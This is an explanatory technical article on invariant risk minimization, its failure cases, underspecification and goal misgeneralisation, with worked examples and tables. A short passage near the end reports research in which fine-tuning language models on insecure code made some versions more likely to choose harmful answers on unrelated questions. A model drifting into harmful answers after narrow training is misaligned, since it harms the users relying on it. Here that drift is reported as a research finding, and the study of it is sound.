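The results for the trained networks are averages over ten runs. A rule based on colour alone would score 85% in training and 10% in the test, so the ERM network relied mostly on colour. IRMv1 came within about six percentage points of a network given no colour information. But it was not perfectly invariant, because the share of positive labels for the same output still differed between environments, especially at extreme outputs, where there were few examples.

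The way the settings were chosen favoured IRMv1 in this comparison. According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues picked the settings for ERM arbitrarily, but for IRMv1 they tried random settings and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments. The 66.9% result therefore shows that IRMv1 can find a good predictor, but not that someone without test data would know which one to keep.

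Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) found in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* that, on a modified Colored MNIST, IRMv1 needed extensive tuning of both λ and the number of initial training rounds run before the penalty took effect. A penalty that is too weak doesn't enforce invariance, while one that is too strong stops the network from learning useful patterns.

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, describe an extreme case of too strong a penalty. In their experiments, IRMv1 often produced a network that output almost zero for every image, even when they applied the penalty only late in training. On the original version of Colored MNIST, the network's average loss was 0.69 in both training and test, the logistic loss of a predictor that always outputs zero. Yet its accuracy was 73% in training and 23% in the test. The sign of its tiny outputs apparently still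 depended on the colour, while adding almost nothing to the penalty.

### Why the scalar test is weaker than invariance

IRMv1 can return the wrong predictor even when it is trained perfectly. Theorem 4 compares the scalar head only with other linear heads, but the ideal objective allows any function as the head.

Every truly invariant predictor passes the scalar test, because if no function of the output could improve the predictions, rescaling them cannot either. The reverse is false. For squared loss, a predictor f passes in an environment if

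E[f(X)·(f(X) − Y)] = 0

Grouping the examples by the predictor's output a turns this into

Σ P(f(X) = a) × a × (a − E[Y | f(X) = a]) = 0, summing over all outputs a

True invariance requires the last bracket to be zero for every output, which is the calibration condition. The scalar test only requires the weighted sum to be zero, so predictions that are too confident on some inputs can cancel out predictions that are too cautious on others. Huh and Baidya add that the scalar test compares two averages, E[f(X)Y] and E[f(X)²], both of which can change between environments. A predictor can therefore pass the test in every environment even if the relation between its output and the label changes.

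Kamath and colleagues prove that a linear head on any number of features admits exactly the same predictors as the scalar head if the representation can be any function.

Arjovsky and colleagues knew that the penalty tests for a weaker condition than true invariance. A predictor that always outputs zero passes this test even where the average label isn't zero, but they expected the training loss to rule it out. They left open whether any predictor could pass the test and have a low training loss without being truly invariant.

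### A case where the scalar test picks the wrong rule

Kamath and colleagues found such a predictor in the two-bit model. They reduced the error rate of the stable feature X₁ to α = 0.1 and used training environments with β = 0.2 and β = 0.25. X₁ is now the more accurate feature in both environments, so this should be an easier problem than Colored MNIST.

They looked at odd predictors, meaning those whose output changes sign when both inputs do. In this model, these are exactly the linear rules w₁X₁ + w₂X₂. Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, supplied a neat solution. Write a = 1 − 2α and bₑ = 1 − 2βₑ for the correlations of the two features with the label. The features' correlation with each other is abₑ, and the scalar condition becomes

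w₁² + w₂² + 2abₑw₁w₂ = aw₁ + bₑw₂

Subtracting the equation for one environment from that for the other gives

2aw₁w₂ = w₂

This holds if w₂ = 0, in which case w₁ is either 0 or a. These are the zero rule and the true IRM rule. But it also holds if w₁ = 1/(2a), and then

w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²))

These two further solutions exist when a² is greater than 1/2, which means that α is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. With α = 0.1, the four odd solutions are:

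| Rule | w₁ | w₂ | Prediction at (1, 1) | Prediction at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True IRM rule | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extra rule, following X₂ | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.956 | 0.294 |
| Extra rule, opposing X₂ | 0.625 | −0.331 | 0.294 | 0.956 |

The original Colored MNIST has α = 0.25, which is outside the range where the extra rules appear. At this value, the scalar version and the ideal objective return the same rule.

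The extra rule that follows X₂ passes because its errors cancel. When X₁ = 1, its predictions compare with the true expected labels as follows:

| Environment | X₂ | Prediction | Expected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 | 1 | 0.956 | 0.946 |
| β = 0.2 | −1 | 0.294 | 0.385 |
| β = 0.25 | 1 | 0.956 | 0.929 |
| β = 0.25 | −1 | 0.294 | 0.500 |

The rule is too confident when the features agree and too cautious when they disagree. These two errors contribute 0.0069 and −0.0069 to the weighted sum at β = 0.2, and 0.018 and −0.018 at β = 0.25.

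The choice between the four rules then depends on the training loss, which is lowest for the rule that follows X₂. The next table compares this rule with the true IRM rule and with ERM, which predicts 0.938 at (1, 1) and 0.446 at (1, −1). The loss is again half the squared error.

| Method | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
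| Scalar-head IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

(Kamath and colleagues give ERM's loss at β = 0.9 as 0.28, but their predictions give 0.30. The order is the same with either figure.) The penalty in the scalar version raises the loss above ERM's both in training and in the new environment. All three rules take their sign from X₁ and are right 90% of the time in every environment, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them.

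The same problem occurs with logistic loss. Kamath and colleagues give an example with α = 0.05 and β equal to 0.1 and 0.2, and report similar cases whenever α is below about 0.077.

### Why more environments and larger penalties do not help

Collecting data from more environments of this kind would not remove the extra rules, as Kamath and colleagues prove in their Proposition 5. For any fixed predictor, the probability of each combination of features and label changes linearly with β. The derivative in the penalty is an average over these combinations, so it has the form F + βG, where F and G depend on the predictor but not on the environment. If the derivative is zero at two different values of β, F and G must both be zero, so the derivative is zero at every β. Geometrically, the ellipses for all these environments pass through the same four points.

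Adding environments can still change which of the four rules has the lowest training loss. The rule that follows X₂ has a lower loss than the true IRM rule when β averages less than about 0.29 across the training environments. When the average is above about 0.71, the rule that opposes X₂ has the lowest loss. The scalar version returns the true IRM rule only when the average is between these two values, regardless of the number of environments.

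Increasing λ doesn't help either, because it makes the predictor rely more on the spurious feature, X₂. At λ = 0, IRMv1 gives the ERM rule, which has weights of 0.69 on X₁ and 0.25 on X₂. As λ grows, the solution moves smoothly to the scalar-head rule, which has weights of 0.625 and 0.33.

The scalar condition shows why. The part that varies with the environment is proportional to w₂(2aw₁ − 1), which can be made zero in two ways. Removing X₂ entirely raises the training loss a lot, while reducing w₁ from 0.69 to 0.625 raises it very little. Lowering w₁ makes the predictions too small overall, and raising w₂ corrects that. The ERM rule also nearly satisfies the condition from the start. Its penalty, summed over both environments, is only about 0.0000035, so λ has to be in the thousands before the penalty has much effect.

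Chen and colleagues describe a failure of IRMv1 that no tuning can fix. In the two-bit model with α = 0.1 and β equal to 0.11 and 0.4, the true IRM rule and an extra rule both have zero penalty, but the extra rule has the lower training loss. The IRMv1 objective is therefore lower for the extra rule at every λ. They show that adding a third term, the variance of the risk across environments, restores the correct set of rules in this model. The true IRM rule has the same risk in every environment, while the risk of the extra rules changes with β.

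Gradient descent can also stop at a rule that isn't the best of the four. Huh and Baidya studied a regression problem with one stable and one spurious feature. Its penalty equations have the same form as in the two-bit model, with a = 0.75, and the ellipses again cross at four points. With a penalty weight of 50,000, the result depended strongly on the starting point, and most runs did not end at the true invariant rule.

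### What neural networks did

Kamath and colleagues repeated the Colored MNIST experiment to see whether these failures occur in practice. They used the original type of network with squared loss and trained it 100 times, with settings drawn at random from the ranges that Arjovsky and colleagues used. This avoided choosing settings by their test results.

On the original problem, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, though not quite as low as the best invariant rule. But someone without test data would have to choose the network with the lowest objective on the training environments, and that network did notably worse in the test than always outputting zero.

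With α = 0.1 and training environments at β = 0.2 and 0.25, IRMv1 lost its advantage and had about the same test loss as ERM. For both methods, the network chosen on training data did about as well as the zero rule. The theory predicts that IRMv1 should have done worse than ERM, but it assumes exact averages, a network that can recognise every digit and training that finds the global minimum, none of which holds in practice.

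The failure became clearer when Kamath and colleagues made the network process colour and shape separately, which is closer to the two-bit model. It was clearest when they also swapped the features' roles, making colour stable and shape spurious. The failure was generally less visible with logistic loss.

Huh and Baidya later found a larger gap with logistic loss, on a version of Colored MNIST with less label noise. They replaced the simple penalty with an augmented Lagrangian, a method that keeps adjusting the weight on each constraint according to how far the network still violates it. This enforced the scalar condition without the collapse to zero. The network's accuracy fell only from 93% in training to 91% in the test, but its loss rose from 0.17 to 0.47. A network trained on data where colour carried no information about the label had a loss of 0.22 in training and 0.24 in the test.

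## How can different functions be optimal in every training environment?

A better approximation than IRMv1 would remove the mistakes of the scalar test, but several functions could still be optimal in every training environment, even with unlimited data and exact optimisation. A stable proxy may lower the training loss, so a predictor that uses it scores better on the objective. Two features may be identical in training, so predictors that use either one score the same. Sometimes several predictors are invariant over all environments, seen and unseen, but the wrong one has the lowest training loss.

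### A stable proxy

Adding a third bit to the two-bit model gives a simple example of a stable proxy. (We constructed this extension as an illustration. It does not come from Kamath and colleagues.) Suppose each image also carries a watermark:

X₃ = Y, with the sign flipped with probability 0.05

This rate is the same in both training environments. The shape, X₁, still has an error rate of 25%, and the colour, X₂, still has error rates of 10% and 20% in the two environments. All the errors are independent.

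As before, a representation that keeps only the shape passes and one that keeps only the colour fails. Keeping only the watermark, or the watermark and the shape together, also passes, because neither feature's error rate changes between the environments. With the watermark alone, the expected label is 0.9 when X₃ = 1. With both features, it is 0.966 when both are 1, and 0.727 when the watermark is 1 and the shape is −1. When the two disagree, the expected label has the same sign as the watermark, because the watermark shifts the odds by a factor of 19 and the shape only by a factor of 3.

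The table compares the resulting rules in training and in a new environment where the watermark reverses and is wrong 95% of the time. The loss is half the squared error. For ERM, which uses all three bits, the training figures are averages, and the colour is wrong 15% of the time in the new environment.

| Rule uses | Invariant in training | Training loss | Loss after reversal | Accuracy in training and after reversal |
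|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Yes | 0.375 | 0.375 | 75% and 75% |
| Watermark | Yes | 0.095 | 1.715 | 95% and 5% |
| Shape and watermark | Yes | 0.089 | 1.522 | 95% and 5% |
| All three bits (ERM) | No | 0.068 | 0.946 | 95% and 5% |

IRM chooses the rule based on shape and watermark. Some representations that mix in the colour also pass, but none gives a lower loss. IRM's decision always follows the watermark, so its accuracy drops from 95% to 5% when the watermark reverses. ERM's decisions also follow the watermark, but the colour makes it less confident when the watermark is wrong, so its loss is lower than IRM's. Removing the unstable feature made IRM rely more on the stable proxy.

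One more training environment can prevent this. If the watermark is wrong 30% of the time there, the expected label for X₃ = 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and the representation that keeps only the watermark fails. The one that keeps both fails too, because the expected label when both are 1 falls from 0.966 to 0.75. IRM then returns the shape rule. With exact averages, even a tiny change in the watermark's error rate would be enough, but adding any number of environments with the same error rate would make no difference, however much the colour varied.

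The training data don't show that the watermark is the proxy and the shape is the intended feature, because in the model both are copies of the label with a fixed error rate. If a new environment changed the handwriting but kept the watermark, the watermark would be the better feature to use. Which feature is spurious therefore depends on environments outside the training set.

### An exact tie

In the watermark example, the objective favours the wrong rule. If a proxy always equals the intended feature in training, the objective favours neither. Suppose the watermark copies the shape instead of the label, so that X₃ = X₁ in every training image. Then 0.5X₁, 0.5X₃ and any other rule w₁X₁ + w₃X₃ whose weights add up to 0.5 make identical predictions throughout training, so they have the same loss in each environment and the same IRMv1 penalty.

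The rules differ only on inputs where the shape and the watermark disagree. These inputs lie outside the support of the training data, so even unlimited training examples would never include one. A neural network could also compute something else on these inputs, such as a constant, without changing any of its training predictions.

The training procedure then decides which function comes out. For a linear rule trained by gradient descent, this is easy to calculate. The two features have the same value in every example, so each step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between the weights never changes. The starting point therefore determines the final rule:

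| Starting weights on shape and watermark | Final weights | When the two disagree, the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 | outputs zero |
| 0.2 and 0 | 0.35 and 0.15 | follows the shape |
| 0 and 0.2 | 0.15 and 0.35 | follows the watermark |

The scale of the features also matters. If the watermark takes the values 2 and −2, each step changes its weight twice as much as the other feature's weight. Starting from zero, training ends with weights of 0.1 and 0.2, so the watermark contributes 0.4 of the total output of 0.5 and determines the output's sign whenever the two features disagree. The IRMv1 penalty cannot correct this, because it depends only on predictions for training inputs and so changes the two weights in the same proportion.

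Lopez-Paz gives the example of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, learning to add three-digit binary numbers. It can do this without error either by memorising a table of sums or by learning to carry digits properly. Both solutions give the same answers in training, but only carrying works for longer numbers. Even a network that carries correctly for three digits could do something else for four, because the training objective doesn't constrain it there.

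### Several predictors that are invariant everywhere

So far, the problem has been that the training environments did not include a case that separates the intended feature from the proxy. Kamath and colleagues construct an example where the training environments are enough to identify the invariant set perfectly, but IRM still selects a poor predictor.

The inputs X₁ and X₂ each take the values −1, 0 and 1, and the label is 1 or −1. X₁ takes its three values equally often in every environment. The distribution of X₂ depends on a number θ between −1/6 and 1/3:

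P(X₂ = 1) = P(X₂ = −1) = 1/3 − θ

P(X₂ = 0) = 1/3 + 2θ

The two inputs are independent, and the expected label given both is

E[Y | X₁, X₂] = 0.3(X₁ + X₂) + g(X₁, X₂)

The correction g depends on θ, but Kamath and colleagues designed it to average to zero given either input alone. The expected label is therefore 0.3X₁ given X₁ and 0.3X₂ given X₂ for every θ. Both f₁ = 0.3X₁ and f₂ = 0.3X₂ are thus invariant over all environments, but they give opposite predictions whenever one input is 1 and the other is −1.

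Combining the two inputs doesn't give an invariant predictor, because the correction no longer averages out. When both inputs are 1, for example, the expected label is 0.657 at θ = −0.1 and 0.631 at θ = −0.05. Kamath and colleagues state in Proposition 6 that every predictor that is invariant over all environments depends on at most one of the two inputs, and that almost any two or more training environments are enough to identify the set of these predictors exactly.

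Both predictors are invariant, so IRM selects between them by training loss. Half the squared error is 0.47 for f₁ in every environment and 0.47 + 0.09θ for f₂. The difference comes from how often X₂ is zero, because f₂ then outputs zero and uses no information. For example, X₂ might be the result of a laboratory test, recorded as 0 when the test isn't ordered, and some hospitals might order it for most patients while others rarely do.

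| θ | How often X₂ is not zero | Loss of f₁ | Loss of f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 87% | 0.47 | 0.461 |
| −0.05 | 77% | 0.47 | 0.466 |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0.47 | 0.479 |
| 0.3 | 7% | 0.47 | 0.497 |

If θ is negative in all the training environments, f₂ has the lower loss in each of them and IRM selects it. But f₂'s loss approaches 0.5 as θ approaches 1/3, while f₁'s loss stays at 0.47, so f₁ has the better worst case. Adding more environments with negative θ would not change which function IRM selects. IRM selects f₁ only if θ is positive on average across the training environments.

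The harm is much smaller than with the watermark. At its worst, f₂ does about as well as a rule that always outputs zero, and its predictions remain calibrated in every environment. Still, the example shows that identifying the invariant set does not identify the best predictor for new environments. Koyama and Yamaguchi's guarantee does not cover this case because no single invariant feature can be used to compute both f₁ and f₂.

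A stricter definition of invariance would select f₁ here. Kamath and colleagues consider requiring the joint distribution of the features and the label to be the same in every environment, which also makes the loss the same. This excludes X₂, because the proportion of cases where it is zero changes between environments. But no representation can meet this requirement if the share of each label varies, so the requirement would be useless for many real problems. They conclude that the right notion of invariance depends on what is known about the full set of environments.

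### Equal scores, different behaviour

These examples are artificial, but trained networks show similar behaviour. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from the usual account of spurious features, in which the most accurate predictor in training has to use them. On that account, two identically trained networks should have the same defects, whereas under an underspecified procedure their defects may differ.

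An epidemic model is a simple example. Infections at first grow almost exponentially, at a rate that depends on how quickly the disease spreads and how long people stay infectious. Many combinations of the two produce the same growth rate, so the early data are not enough to identify the right one. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent and found that the result depended on the starting value for the infectious period. Two fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

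They then tested neural networks by training the same model repeatedly and changing only small details, usually the random seed, which sets the initial weights and other chance elements of training. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from a single version already trained on 300 million images. The table gives the mean accuracy on ordinary test images, two kinds of corrupted image and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings. The standard deviation across copies is in brackets, in percentage points.

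| Network | Ordinary images | Pixelated | Altered contrast | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% (0.1) | 19.7% (2.4) | 9.1% (0.8) | 25.9% (0.2) |
| BiT | 86.2% (0.1) | 55.5% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied up to about 20 times as much on some corrupted ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones. The larger network was more accurate throughout, but its copies still differed.

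An experiment with retinal photographs is closer to the setting of IRM, because the images came from different types of camera, which can count as environments. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease in images from four camera types, then tested the copies on a fifth. Performance varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set. Two copies had nearly identical calibration curves on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the fifth, so an invariance test based on calibration would not have helped anyone choose between them.

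The same thing happened with BERT, an early language model. Researchers trained it from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models agreed about equally well with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then used the models to compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with versions about a man or a woman. But the correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

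None of these experiments used IRM, and most involve near-ties rather than exact ties. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16% of ordinary test images and 51% of ObjectNet images, so they were different functions even on the ordinary images. The results show that networks with equal average scores can give very different answers, but they don't show how many of the networks would have passed an invariance test.

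### Two rules that agree on all the training data

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as true or false. They chose the training data so that two rules would fit it equally well. The first rule checks that a string contains equally many opening and closing parentheses. The second also checks that they are properly nested, so that no parenthesis closes before one has opened. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The test strings, such as ")(", satisfied only the counting rule.

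All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the training type, but they treated the test strings very differently:

- 66 models accepted every test string, as the counting rule requires.
- 28 models rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires.
- 18 models accepted a string if it began with an opening parenthesis and rejected it otherwise.

The rest fell in between. The last group's behaviour is surprising because judging strings by their first symbol would have failed on the training data. These models evidently used a better rule for familiar strings and the first-symbol rule for unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the first-symbol rule was left over from early training, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on strings of the training type. So when two sensible rules fit the training data equally well, a model can still learn a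 function that matches neither.

Which rule a model learned depended on several features of the training procedure. Of the models that followed the counting rule exactly, 61 had one layer, five had three and none had two. Weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's weights small, favoured counting in models with one or three layers but nesting in those with two. Changing only the random initial weights, or only the random order of the training examples, could shift the share of rejected test strings by more than 90 percentage points.

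Li and colleagues found a similar split in 79 small language models that learned to turn English statements into questions. The training sentences were consistent with two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main clause's auxiliary there. When the rules gave different questions, some models followed the first rule and others followed the second.

### The coin at the end of the level

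Goals can also tie. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for the results of their actions. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin brings a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

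The 100,000 levels varied in many ways, but "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were equivalent in every level, so dividing the levels into environments for IRM would not have helped. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general definition of this situation. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the goals have exactly the same optimal policies (rules for choosing actions) under every training distribution. The paper proves that training in such an environment may result in goal misgeneralisation.

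Different parts of the same agent can even learn different proxies. In the CoinRun agent, one component chose moves and another estimated future reward. These estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it every one of the 114 times it got there, although its estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall. Its movements fitted the goal "go right", while its reward estimates fitted "be at the wall".

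In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and was then offered a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward was equally consistent with preferring yellow things and preferring lines, so the agent's preference for colour must have come from the network and the way it learned.

The agent's success rate can be misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way still collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. But a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way to the end. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and the small difference may reflect its greater skill at staying alive.

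### How much variation breaks the tie?

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere.

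Other tasks need more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese placed within a region around the top right corner of a maze. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until this region was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few informative levels, meaning levels that distinguish the true goal from the proxy, may not be enough. It assumes that training finds a policy whose average reward is within ε of the highest possible, where the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1. If the share of informative levels is no larger than ε, a policy that always pursues the proxy can meet this standard. For example, if 1% of levels are informative and training stops within 0.01 of the optimum, the agent can pursue the proxy even in those levels. The theorem shows only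 that such a policy exists, not that training will find it.

One set of experiments trained agents in simple mazes and varied the share of informative levels from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, the agents pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10% in two of the three tasks and about 1% in the third, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general threshold. Training that sought out levels where the agent fell far short of the best possible reward was usually more robust, because it made the informative levels more common.

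In the watermark example, a single environment of any size was enough to remove the proxy if its error rate differed, because the ideal objective requires exact optimality in each environment. The maze agents instead maximised an average over all levels, so a rare exception had little effect on them.

### Language models

Using larger models and much more training data reduces some of these differences. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of language models that differed only in their random seed. The models first became more alike and then diverged sharply. All but the smaller ones then slowly converged again, and larger models did so faster. The models agreed more on frequent words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and those that carry more of the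 meaning. However, two models that agree on ordinary text can still differ on inputs unlike anything in their training data.

Later training can also leave the choice between functions open. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) treats a language model as a mixture of policies that behave differently on different kinds of task. Reinforcement learning may change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies. With enough training, the mixture should concentrate on the policies that earn the most reward on the training tasks. If two of these policies earn equal reward on those tasks but behave differently elsewhere, the reward does not favour either.

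The effect of fine-tuning can also depend on the model's earlier state. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes fine-tuning versions of a language model, saved at different points in its initial training, on the same examples of insecure code. Earlier research had found that such examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Some versions became measurably more likely to choose harmful answers, while others became slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly as initial training progressed. The versions differed in more than their random seed, so this is not an example of equally good solutions to the same training problem. But the fine-tuning data alone did not determine how the model would behave on other questions.

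## How many environments single out one predictor in the linear case?

In the earlier example, one extra environment was enough to remove the watermark, but only because the watermark had a different error rate there. Someone who doesn't know which features are spurious cannot choose such an environment on purpose. For linear predictors, theorists have worked out how many environments are enough if the environments differ in a general way. That number depends heavily on the assumptions made about the data.

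### One equation per environment

A linear rule on d inputs has d coefficients. Under squared loss, the scalar test restricts them to an ellipsoid in each environment. Each additional environment should reduce the dimension of the set of shared solutions by one, so d environments should leave only isolated points, as the two environments in Example 1 do.

However, the environments have to differ in the right way. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so the second half repeats the first equation. Splitting a dataset by the value of some variable produces different distributions, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it can also introduce spurious correlations and destroy the invariance. Some differences between environments also don't help, as in the two-bit model, where adding new values of β never removed the extra rules. A theorem about the number of environments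 therefore needs a precise definition of diversity.

### Theorem 9 and linear general position

Arjovsky and colleagues give such a definition for regression. In their model, the label depends on hidden features Z₁ through a fixed linear relation:

Y = γ·Z₁ + ε

The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. A second group of hidden features, Z₂, may be correlated with Z₁ and the noise in any way, and these correlations can change between environments. For example, Z₁ might contain the causes of the label and Z₂ its effects. The d inputs are linear mixtures of Z₁ and Z₂, and some linear map can recover Z₁ from them exactly. The intended rule recovers Z₁ and applies γ to it.

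Suppose a linear representation Φ has rank r, so it keeps r independent combinations of the inputs and discards the other d − r dimensions. By Theorem 9, if the training environments lie in linear general position of degree r, a head on Φ that is optimal in all of them is optimal in every environment in E_all.

The proof is short. Let x be the difference between the coefficients of a candidate rule and those of the intended rule. In environment e, the average product of each input with the candidate's error is

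qₑ = E[XₑXₑᵀ]x − E[Xₑεₑ]

The head is optimal in every environment only if Φqₑ = 0 for each e, so every qₑ must lie within the d − r dimensions that Φ discards. Linear general position means that, for every non-zero x, the vectors qₑ span more than d − r dimensions. Both conditions can hold only if x = 0, which means the candidate is the intended rule.

The definition also requires the number of environments to be greater than

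d − r + d/r

A count of equations and unknowns explains this formula. Each environment contributes r equations, one for each feature that Φ keeps. The unknowns are the d coefficients in x and the r(d − r) numbers needed to specify which r-dimensional set of combinations Φ keeps. With m environments, the equations outnumber the unknowns when mr > d + r(d − r), and dividing by r gives the formula. For d = 20:

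| Rank of Φ | d − r + d/r | Smallest number of environments above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 40 |
| 2 | 28 | 29 |
| 5 | 19 | 20 |
| 10 | 12 | 13 |

(The theorem itself asks for "at least" the number in the middle column, but the definition of general position requires more than that.)

Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that, with enough environments, the collections of input covariance matrices that violate general position have measure zero, so matrices drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never violate it. But real environments needn't differ at random. In the two-bit model only β varies, and this is enough to break the condition. With α = 0.1, the extra rule that follows X₂ has a qₑ of (−0.016, 0.031) at β = 0.2 and (−0.043, 0.081) at β = 0.25. The vectors for every β point in the same direction, so they never span a second dimension.

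### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to a representation of a given rank, but nothing in the IRM objective rewards a high rank. With 20 inputs and 20 environments, the theorem would cover a representation of rank 10, but training might find a rule that only a rank-1 representation can produce. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, make this objection and conclude that the theorem gives no guarantee for the solution of the objective. They also object that d counts the observed inputs, not the features underlying them. An image might have thousands of pixels but only a few dozen underlying features, and the formula would require thousands of environments.

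IRMv1 outputs a single number, but this doesn't fix the rank of Φ at 1, because a representation of higher rank may produce the same rule. By the second half of Theorem 4, Φ can be any matrix that maps all the rule's training gradients to zero but keeps the rule's own direction. The highest possible rank is d minus the number of dimensions the gradients span. This maximum can be calculated after training.

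The count can also be far too high, and Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic. One reason is that it treats all d coefficients of the candidate as free, although a rule built on Φ can only combine the r features that Φ keeps. Replacing d by r in the count of unknowns lowers the threshold to d − r + 1, or 20 instead of 39 at rank 1. This argument is only heuristic.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* reports a synthetic experiment with only three training environments and 20 inputs, ten of them causes of the label and ten of them effects. The experiment varied whether the inputs were scrambled, whether a hidden variable influenced everything, and which noise level changed between environments. In all eight combinations, IRMv1 estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction. The paper suggests that in such problems the expected labels cannot match in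 even two environments unless the representation has extracted the causes, but it leaves open which problems have this property.

### A Gaussian model with a sharper threshold

Rosenfeld and colleagues study classification in a model where the threshold depends only on the number of spurious features. The label y is 1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise. It determines the centre of two groups of Gaussian features:

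z_c ~ Gaussian(y·μ_c, σ_c²I)

z_s ~ Gaussian(y·μₑ, σₑ²I)

The d_c invariant features z_c have the same mean and variance parameters in every environment, while the parameters of the d_s spurious features z_s change with the environment. Rosenfeld and colleagues call the spurious features "environmental" because the label causes them in this setup and their correlation with it is real. I is the identity matrix, so within each class the features are independent and those in the same group have equal variance. In the linear case, the model's input is an invertible linear mixture of both groups, with unlimited data from each environment.

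The best predictor that ignores z_s computes the log-odds of the label as 2μ_c·z_c/σ_c² plus a constant. More generally, if a single feature has mean m in one class and −m in the other, with variance s² in both, its best coefficient is 2m/s². A feature therefore has the same best coefficient in two environments if m and s² change by the same factor.

Theorem 5.1 has two parts:

- With more than d_s environments, and under two non-degeneracy conditions, any linear representation with a shared optimal head other than zero ignores the spurious features completely.
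- With d_s environments or fewer, if their spurious means are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others), some linear representation uses spurious features and still has a shared optimal head. Its error rate and logistic loss are both lower than those of the best predictor that ignores them.

In the second case, solving the IRM problem exactly gives a predictor that relies on spurious features, because such a predictor satisfies the constraint and has the lower training loss. The failure therefore does not come from poor optimisation or too little data.

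### A spurious direction with a stable coefficient

Two spurious features and two environments are enough to show how this happens. Let the spurious means for y = 1 be (1, 0) in the first environment and (0, 2) in the second, with variances 1 and 2. Neither feature is stable by itself, because the best coefficient for the first feature is 2 in the first environment and 0 in the second, while the best coefficient for the second feature is 0 in the first environment and 2 in the second.

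Now combine them by projecting onto the direction (1, 1)/√2:

| Spurious mean | Variance | Mean along (1, 1)/√2 | Best coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −1.41 | −2.83 |

The first two rows are the training environments. The projected mean and the variance both double between them, so the best coefficient stays the same. A head that applies this coefficient to the feature is optimal in both environments and satisfies the IRM constraint, although the feature is entirely spurious. The third row is a new environment where the relation reverses and the best coefficient is about −2.83, so including it in training would rule the feature out.

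The harm from the feature depends on how it compares with the invariant features. Suppose there is one invariant feature, with μ_c = 0.5 and σ_c = 1, and both labels are equally common. The table gives the accuracy of three rules that are all invariant across the two training environments.

| Rule uses | First environment | Second environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 69% | 69% | 69% |
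| Spurious direction | 76% | 84% | 8% |
| Both | 81% | 87% | 19% |

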